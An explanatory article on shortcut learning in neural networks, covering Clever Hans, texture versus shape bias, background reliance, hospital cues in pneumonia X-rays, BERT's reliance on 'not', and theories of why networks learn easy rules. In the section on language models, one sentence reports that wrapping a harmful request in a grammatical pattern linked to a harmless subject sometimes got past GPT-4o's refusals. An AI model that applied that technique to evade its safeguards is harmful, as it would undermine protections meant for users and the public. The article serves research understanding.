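# Shortcut learning: why neural networks adopt easy rules that fail on new data

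## What a shortcut is, from Clever Hans to neural networks

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task with a rule that works well on familiar data but fails when conditions change. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the answers people supplied. Training depends only on this match, so a network that correctly labels photographs of cows may be responding to the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term and argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of machine learning are symptoms of this problem. The Clever Hans effect, named after a horse, is an older term for the same problem.

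### Clever Hans

Hans lived in Berlin, where his owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, believed he had taught him to count, calculate, read and recognise musical notes. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made ordinary fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, examined whether the questioners were helping Hans on purpose. It reported that it could find no trick and recommended further investigation. Later accounts sometimes wrongly say that the commission certified that the horse could think.

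The psychologist Oskar Pfungst did most of that work. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

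The blind trials had shown that Hans could not add and needed to see a person who knew the answer. Pfungst found out why by watching the questioners. After posing a problem, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that Hans could answer correctly even when the questioner's back was to him, so he was not reading faces, as popular versions of the story claim. Finally, Pfungst gave the signal deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14, which showed that he was responding to the movement.

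At an ordinary exhibition, a horse that calculates and a horse that watches people's heads produce the same taps, so collecting more correct answers in the same way could not have distinguished them. *Model Science* (2025) recounts a similar case in machine learning, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that recognised horses accurately was relying on a copyright tag common in the horse photographs.

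Although the Hans case fits well, Geirhos and colleagues mention it only in passing, in a list of earlier terms. They build their analogy on two other cases. In one, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for odour. The case is a clear illustration, but it is much weaker evidence than Pfungst's tables because it rests on a private communication from the early 1990s.

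The other case is an invented student, Bob, who memorizes a history chapter while his classmate Alice tries to understand it. Bob does better on the exam, which asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. Education researchers call Bob's method surface learning, which helps on multiple-choice exams but typically fails on essay questions.

### Two kinds of test, four kinds of rule

Machine learning researchers have mostly tested their models the way Bob's school tested Bob. They randomly split one collection of data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set. The test examples are new to the model but are sampled from the same distribution as the training examples, a setup called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. An i.i.d. test catches a model that has merely memorised its training set, but not one that relies on a regularity running through the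 whole collection, because the random split puts that regularity into both parts. Catching the second kind of model requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, as Pfungst's blind trials of Clever Hans in effect did.

Any trained model implements a decision rule that maps inputs to outputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the tests they pass, starting with all possible rules and narrowing the set in steps. In their toy example, a model labels small images as stars or moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

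Most conceivable rules do not even fit the training set. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails because moons contain white pixels too. A smaller set of rules fits the training images but fails on new images from the same source. These are overfitting solutions, and a model that had memorised each training image with its label would be an extreme case. A still smaller set also works on new images from the same source, which is called passing the i.i.d. test. Standard benchmarks test nothing further, and at least three quite different rules pass. One uses shape, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars) and one uses location.

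A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test that the intended solution passes. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted, which in this example is to judge by shape. The three rules perform as follows.

| Decision rule | Training set and i.i.d. test | O.o.d. test with objects moved | O.o.d. test with sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | passes | passes | passes |
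| White-pixel count | passes | passes | fails |
| Location | passes | fails | passes |

Neither o.o.d. test exposes both shortcuts, so a model that passes one test may still be using the shortcut that test doesn't expose. This is presumably why the published version of the paper requires the intended solution to perform well on "all relevant" o.o.d. tests.

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer fully connected network on the task, it easily handled the i.i.d. test but fell to chance accuracy once they controlled for location. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weights, so a location rule is simple. The network only has to add up the brightness in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, subtract the brightness in the other two, and answer "star" if the result is positive. A shape rule, by contrast, has to find points and curves wherever they are in the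 image.

According to a footnote in the longer preprint, a convolutional network would be unable to take this shortcut "by design", which is the usual textbook view but is too strong. The reasoning is that a convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of the image, so if a later layer keeps only the strongest response, the position of that response should be lost. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch at the top left or the bottom right of an image and found that a convolutional network with a single layer could tell the two apart perfectly. The network can do this because a filter near the border extends past the image into space that engineers commonly fill with zeros, so pixels near the edge are processed slightly differently from the others. In deep networks the effect reaches far into the image.

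Their second experiment resembles the stars and moons example. The network had to say whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, but in the training images one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A convolutional network with zero padding scored 99.8% when the test images kept this arrangement and 8.4% when they swapped it. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the network was relying on vertical position nearly all the time. Changing the border treatment so that every part of the filter was applied to every pixel gave 89.7% on both tests.

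Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, also found that zero padding, a common design, leads networks to encode position. But they report that networks without padding cannot encode position, whereas such a network relied on location even more heavily in the red-and-green task. The version of the shortcut paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* lacks the footnote and keeps only the milder statement that convolutions make location harder to use, which seems right.

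### Whose intention?

Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Three of them say more directly in *Shortcuts* (2020), a version for general readers in The Gradient, that location and shape are both valid solutions given the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to settle on the one that people would choose. One could conclude that "shortcut" just means a rule we dislike.

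Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what people want the model for. Anyone can check which rule a model implements and how it scores on a particular out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, but the model's purpose determines which o.o.d. tests are relevant. If von Osten had advertised a horse that could detect head movements too small for a circus manager to see, the same taps would have been a success. Location is not a bad cue in itself either. Kayhan and van Gemert remark that a network should use it where it truly separates the classes, and in ordinary photographs the sky does tend to be at the top and the sofa near the bottom. The intended rule also doesn't have to be the one humans use, since in medicine the designers may want a rule that beats the doctors'.

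Calling a rule a shortcut is therefore like calling a road a detour, which can be true or false only once there is a destination. In practice, designers often state the intended solution late. Geirhos and colleagues admit that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people turn to machine learning. Designers may then be tempted to work out what they intended by looking at what went wrong.

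A second weakness of the definition is that it sorts rules by test results without identifying the cue. If the relevant tests included blurred images, a network that relies on shape but does poorly on those images would count as using a shortcut, even though it has little in common with a network that relies on location. Identifying the cue requires a control that changes one thing at a time, as Pfungst's did.

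### Generalising in the wrong direction

Geirhos and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe a model that fails an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test as failing to generalise, although this is common. Their example is a pattern of curves, unlike anything in the training data, which standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. The networks apply something learned from photographs to a new kind of image, and in that sense they generalise very well. The set of images they confidently label as guitars is enormous, and includes some that look to people like white noise, aeroplanes, cats or food. Yet a rotation or a little added noise, which a person would hardly notice, can change the label they give a photograph.

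The paper calls this a failure "to generalise in the intended direction". A rule that tells stars from moons by location fails in the same way. It can also be applied to hearts, letters and smudges, and it labels any of them a star if it sits at the top right. A wrong answer on new data therefore shows which features the model carried over, and a well-chosen test can make use of this.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a well-chosen test. First, the test data must show a clear shift from the training data, though people need not be able to see it. If the shift is in doubt, researchers can train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Second, the test must have a well-defined intended solution. Training on photographs and testing on white noise fails this condition because white noise has no right answer. Third, most current models must struggle with the test.

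A clear shift and a right answer make a test valid. The last condition, difficulty, makes it worth running, but a test becomes less difficult as models improve. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning designed to remove the shortcut opportunities in the Turing test. Language models began to do suspiciously well on it, and closer study found more shortcut opportunities than the designers had foreseen. An article in The Gradient therefore proposes "rolling" benchmarks that change as models improve. However, if researchers keep only the tests that models fail, those tests will make models look worse than a fair sample would. Such a collection is useful for finding shortcuts but gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

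### Morgan's Canon and its critics

People tend to assume that a system that performs like a human also works like one, which is one reason to demand better tests. Comparative psychologists met this assumption early. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against it, now known as Morgan's Canon, under which an action should not be credited to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machines: "Never attribute to high-level abilities" what shortcut learning can adequately explain.

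In practice, this means testing a deliberately limited model on the same benchmark. If a program can answer questions about a film without access to the film, a good score on those questions does not show that a model understands films. It does not show that the model lacks understanding either, and the canon only provides a default assumption until there is a better test.

This preference for simpler explanations is disputed. Morgan himself warned, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, that the simplicity of an explanation "is no necessary criterion of its truth", and many philosophers would now weaken the canon or drop it. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum*, objects that it guards against only one of two errors. The other, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation, is judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human competence. The shortcut paper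 cites a later work by Buckner, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), to support applying the canon to machines. But that work argues that standard criticisms of neural networks, including their vulnerability to tiny changes in an image, also suffer from comparative bias.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf agree that language models, which are networks trained on text, can be right for the wrong reasons. But they argue that a model can also fail because a side feature of the task suppresses an ability it has. A failed o.o.d. test is then no more conclusive than a passed i.i.d. test. They recommend looking inside the model for the mechanism, but caution that a feature found there may contribute little to the model's behavior.

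Geirhos and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote in the preprint that the limited-model checks are not meant to imply that networks cannot acquire high-level abilities, and that networks "certainly do have the potential to solve complex challenges". The published version omits that sentence, so the canon reads more severely there than they may have meant. With the qualification, the canon is a rule about the burden of proof, and evidence can meet that burden. Pfungst tested both explanations of the horse's answers, thinking and head movements, rather than rejecting the first because the second was simpler.

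In a more recent experiment, which had mixed results, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models grid puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as inside and outside. The models had to complete the grid and state the rule in words. Mitchell describes the experiment in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay drawn from a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time. In the other cases, the stated rule was either wrong or fitted the examples in a way the puzzle's author had not meant. The stated rule may not be the one the model used, so the 70% is only a rough guide to how the models solved the puzzles. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and assuming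 100% for them would have been the error that Buckner describes.

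## The evidence on texture, backgrounds and other cues

The two best-known examples of shortcut learning are image-recognition networks that identify objects by their texture and a network that misses a cow because it is standing on a beach. Later experiments have changed the claim about texture considerably, and the cow example was originally an illustration rather than a measured result.

### Texture against shape

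In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested the then-common view that convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. To make them, they used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They showed 1,280 such images, made from 16 everyday categories, to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

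The usual measure is the shape-bias ratio, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither are not counted, so calling the elephant-skinned cat a bottle does not affect the ratio. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

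A likely reason is that ImageNet photographs can often be classified from small patches alone. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a cat, still put the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. ImageNet therefore has a large shortcut opportunity (a regularity that makes a shortcut possible), though this result alone doesn't show that ordinary networks use the shortcut.

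Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which breaks the link between texture and label but mostly keeps the outline. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures had a shape-bias ratio of 81%. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion better than the version trained on photographs, with blurring as the exception.

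The ResNet-50 trained on photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted pictures, whereas the one trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on photographs. The rule that the first network learned therefore fits the definition of a shortcut well.

### Problems with the ratio

Because the ratio discards most wrong answers, it is a poor measure of how well a model uses either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. Restricting the choice of labels raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%. The networks favored texture in both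 cases, but the shape-bias ratio calculated from these averages would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set.

The human score of 95.9% probably overstates people's preference for shape, because the textures were often poor and people can hardly choose a texture they don't recognise. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shape or the texture in the original images and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

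*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 paper in *PLOS ONE*, shows that networks and people can have similar ratios even when people are far more accurate. In images with only an outer contour and a conflicting texture, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people managed 87% and 56%. Shape therefore made up 56% of the networks' combined score and 61% of people's. People, unlike the networks, were told to judge either shape or texture, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. But the instructions can't explain the gap in shape recognition, because people's shape score exceeds the networks' two scores combined.

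### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the texture claim most directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the cue-conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and the "texture" also included colour and bits of contour. The icons that human participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

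Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They reduced texture by smoothing fine surface detail with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Twenty people saw the same images as the networks and chose from written category names instead of icons.

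A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted global shape. When small squares of the image were shuffled to disrupt local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Each square still contains its texture, so this shuffling should have done little harm if the network relied mainly on texture. The network seems to depend on structures of intermediate size, perhaps an ear or a wheel, which the small squares cut apart.

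The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A network that relied heavily on texture might also perform well after losing half of it. Shuffling also creates seams that no photograph contains, and these may account for some of the lost accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that local shape matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that texture doesn't.

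A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy on pictures cut into nine pieces and rearranged isn't making much use of the overall outline, which also supports part of the original claim. Baker and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They put the surface of one object on the silhouette of another, and the network's top prediction matched the silhouette for only 5 of 40 objects.

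Newer networks have not closed this gap. In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison in *iScience* of people and more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 categories to produce plain black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which keep its internal detail but not its usual outline. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) similarly found that people still recognised objects from scattered fragments of their outlines, while most of the more than 1,000 models tested performed near chance.

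A network that has only seen photographs may fail on a silhouette because the whole picture is unfamiliar, regardless of what it has learned about outlines. This is partly why Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images. The shuffling experiment doesn't have this particular problem, and it also suggests that the overall outline matters little.

Researchers still disagree about whether better training can fix this. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals run only from input to output, comes from their architecture and that more data won't remove it. That is hard to reconcile with the results for ResNet-50. Training on new pictures raised its shape-bias ratio from 22% to 81%, and in Burgert and colleagues' test a modern training recipe raised the accuracy it kept without local shape from 28% to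 62%. But neither change shows that a network has learned to use a whole outline as people do. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the 2018 title makes. Standard networks rely heavily on local detail, of which texture is one kind, and use overall shape less than people do.

### The cow on the beach

The cow example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who use it as an opening illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They gave three photographs to one commercial image labeller, ClarifAI. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the other beach photograph, they included "mammal". Three photographs can show that such errors happen, but not how often they happen or whether the beach background caused them rather than the cow's pose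 or size.

Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from 10 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Fixed cameras make a shortcut possible because the scenery identifies the location and each location has its own mix of species, so a network could learn that pictures with a particular bush usually contain a coyote.

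If background were the whole cause of the gap, removing it should close the gap. Beery and colleagues trained and tested another network on pictures cropped to the animal, and its error rate was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but removing background may not explain all of that change. Cropping also makes the task easier everywhere, because the network no longer has to find a small animal in a large picture. In relative terms the gap grew, from a 115% increase in errors to 140%. Some background also remains inside the crop, and the cameras differ in lighting, angle and distance. The experiment is good evidence that recognition transfers badly to new places, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from background.

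In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks rely on backgrounds by keeping the object and changing only what is behind it. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, some from pictures of the same class and others from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain the same pasting flaws, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from what the background shows. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy or more when the background came from a random class, and networks trained only on the nine classes lost roughly twice as much.

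They also searched for the worst background for each object. For up to 87.5% of the objects that a network could recognise, they found a background that made it answer wrongly. The network is much less likely to fail on an unusual background that wasn't chosen to cause an error. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, still had trouble with context in 2025. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17% accuracy and often gave the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background apparently helped to trigger the usual answer.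 This is a different mistake from calling a cow a beach, but it has a similar source.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of misleading association and found that the best of 15 models answered only 37% of the questions correctly. They built the collection from mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a low score was expected and does not show how often models fail on ordinary pictures. Training a model on artificial examples of some associations raised its accuracy to 78% on others it had not seen, which suggests that training can fix much of the problem. Developers have released several generations of models since these tests.

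### Hospitals and pneumonia

Medical scans provide a clearer case, because researchers could vary how well the shortcut worked. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on new scans from these hospitals and 0.815 on scans from a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given 0.861 on the scans from the first two. A network could also tell those two hospitals' scans apart more than 99.9% of the time. The most convincing evidence came from resampling the data to change the pneumonia rates. When both hospitals had the same rate,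 the network did about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. A tenfold difference in the rate improved its score at the first two hospitals but not at the third.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers had removed the image that the question was about. They could do so from clues in the wording or from knowing which diseases are common. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model can read scans, though a model that guesses well without a scan may still use one when it has it. Finding out whether current models recognise which hospital a scan came from would take another experiment like Zech's.

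### BERT and the word "not"

Language models can find shortcuts in single words. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested the reasoning of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two further statements connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below that of untrained people. But it still reached 71% when it saw the two statements without the claim or the reason.

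The strongest single clue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the questions, and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. A model that used this clue and otherwise guessed would score only about 57%, so BERT must have picked up other clues too. Niven and Kao then added a reversed copy of each question, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that every word occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

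Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a subtler cue of this kind in larger models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* showed that language models can learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject. A model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to a nonsense sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech. The clearest evidence comes from models that the team trained on artificial data to test this, but they also found signs of the effect in GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They could sometimes get past GPT-4o's refusals by putting a harmful request into a grammatical pattern that the model associated with a harmless subject.

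## Why networks learn the easy rule

Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts by saying that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution" to a problem. On its own, this explanation is circular. If the only evidence that a rule is easy is that a network learned it, no experiment could disprove the claim. Researchers can test it if they measure ease separately from what the network learns.

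### Four sources of ease

Geirhos and colleagues name four sources of a network's inductive bias, which is everything that makes some rules easier to learn than others. The first is the architecture. For example, a fully connected network picks up location more readily than a convolutional one. The second is the training data, which determine which shortcuts exist. The third is the loss function, which scores the network's errors and may do little to change a network that already answers correctly. The fourth is the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. Large adjustments at each step lead to simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make complex patterns and memorisation easier.

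Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for networks' general tendency to learn simple rules. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts a finding by Shah and colleagues that networks use simple features even when complex ones predict the label better. It also describes evidence that even optimisers that don't follow gradients favour simple solutions. One explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complex one, so almost any optimiser will tend to find a simple one. If that is right, changing the optimiser won't remove the bias.

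Explaining a network's choice of rule by calling the rule "simple" can be as circular as calling it "easy". *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) avoids this by defining a feature's difficulty as the smallest number of examples from which a given type of network, starting from random weights, can learn it to a set accuracy. In principle, researchers could measure each feature's difficulty separately, then see which feature a network uses when both are available. But the paper assumes that shortcuts are easier than genuine reasoning, which the definition alone doesn't establish.

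### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) answer the objection in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by controlling how easy each feature is for a network to use. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. They generate the data themselves, so they can set both before training starts.

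Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Both numbers come from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *y*μₛ and *y*μ꜀, and the two are correlated within each class. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label, so it rises as the class means move away from zero. The network never sees the two numbers directly. It sees a list of 100 numbers:

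*x* = αₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + α꜀*w*꜀*z*꜀

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random vectors of length 1, and αₛ and α꜀ are amplification factors. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut take up more of the input without making it more informative.

In one of their settings the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the correlation is 0.6, and the shortcut is amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. The class means are then about 1.282 for the core feature and 1.036 for the shortcut. The optimal rule adds the two features with weights in these proportions:

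- core feature: 1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036 ≈ 0.660
- shortcut: 1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282 ≈ 0.267

The subtraction corrects for the information the two features share, so the core feature counts about 2.5 times as much as the shortcut. This rule is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut adds very little accuracy. Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change the optimal rule, which can divide the shortcut by 64 to compensate.

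To find out what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues test it on an even grid of combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀. They measure how closely its answers follow the sign of each feature. Reliance is the figure for the shortcut minus the figure for the core feature, so it is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. They then define:

shortcut bias = the network's reliance − the optimal rule's reliance

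The optimal rule's reliance in this example is about −0.67. Subtracting it matters because a little use of the shortcut is justified, and only the excess is a bias.

Networks trained in this setting relied on the shortcut more than the optimal rule does, and this excess reliance grew with the number of layers. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely mainly on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. When the features were equally predictive and one was amplified 32-fold, networks with nonlinear units were more biased toward the amplified feature than otherwise identical linear networks.

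Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network had a shortcut bias towards it even when the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines cut-out birds with land or water scenes, enlarging the bird or removing patches of background improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their habitat.

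### Why linear networks largely escape

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature is 64 times larger, a weight 64 times smaller gives the same output. The model does fit a larger feature sooner, because that feature produces larger adjustments. But a linear model trained on squared error has one best rule for data like these, and it learns that rule with enough training.

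In a ReLU network, the most common nonlinear kind, each hidden unit outputs its weighted total if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the shortcut is 64 times larger than the core feature, it nearly always decides whether the total is positive, so at the start of training it largely determines which units are active for which examples. Shrinking the weights in later layers can't undo that. Training could still correct the weights going into each unit, but many different settings may fit the data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on what the network learned first.

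Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool that describes training in very wide networks. The kernel measures how much adjusting the network for one example changes its output for another. They show that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean. In the worked example, the products are about 66 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature, and any amplification above about 1.24 would have made the shortcut's product larger. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

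The proof also covers only wide two-layer networks, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together. The worked example breaks the last assumption because its standard deviation of 1 is almost as large as its class means. The experiments are better evidence for the effect than the theorem is.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of tightly packed classes. They show that a linear network also favours a shortcut when most of the training examples carry it. The network learns the shortcut sooner and still gives it more influence after training, but this lasting influence depends on the examples being spread out. Their result is compatible with the earlier one because they vary how common the shortcut is, not how large. A cue's frequency also affects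 how predictive it is, so the training data may justify some of this reliance.

Lim and colleagues also propose measuring availability in real datasets by checking how well a set of labels matches the patterns that the kernel predicts a network will learn fastest. Shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. However, the researchers chose those shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, which brings back some of the circularity. In a cleaner test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, enlarging the patch raised the shortcut's measured availability.

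### When one feature is enough

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network more when it gives the correct answer less probability. If that probability is *p*, the gradient that raises the network's score for the correct answer has size 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised *p* to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, fifty times smaller. The core feature could still improve the prediction slightly, but little gradient remains to make the network learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

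The effect is strongest when the shortcut works on every example. Suppose it works on 95 out of 100, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on those and 0.01 on the other five. The 95 examples exert a combined pressure of 0.95, while the five exceptions exert 4.95. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in capable models this greater pressure from the exceptions can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. But a large network can also memorise the five exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else.

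Cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared error and still found a bias. In a related theory, Puli and colleagues blame the tendency of cross-entropy training to push the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Lim and colleagues conclude that this tendency can't be the whole explanation either. In a linear network, a strong penalty on large outputs removes it, but training then produces the same boundary as squared error, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut.

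A network may not end up relying on the rule it learns first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. The networks learned colour quickly but later relied mainly on the digit itself. Smaller batches, which make each adjustment noisier, reduced the shortcut bias, while adding noise to the images increased it. Li and colleagues argue that theories based on a fixed kernel miss such changes because they treat the network's features as frozen. Their own theory makes the strong assumption that the network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

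### Remedies and what they require

As in the stars and moons example, the training data alone generally can't show which feature is the shortcut. The remedies differ in what outside information they need and who must supply it.

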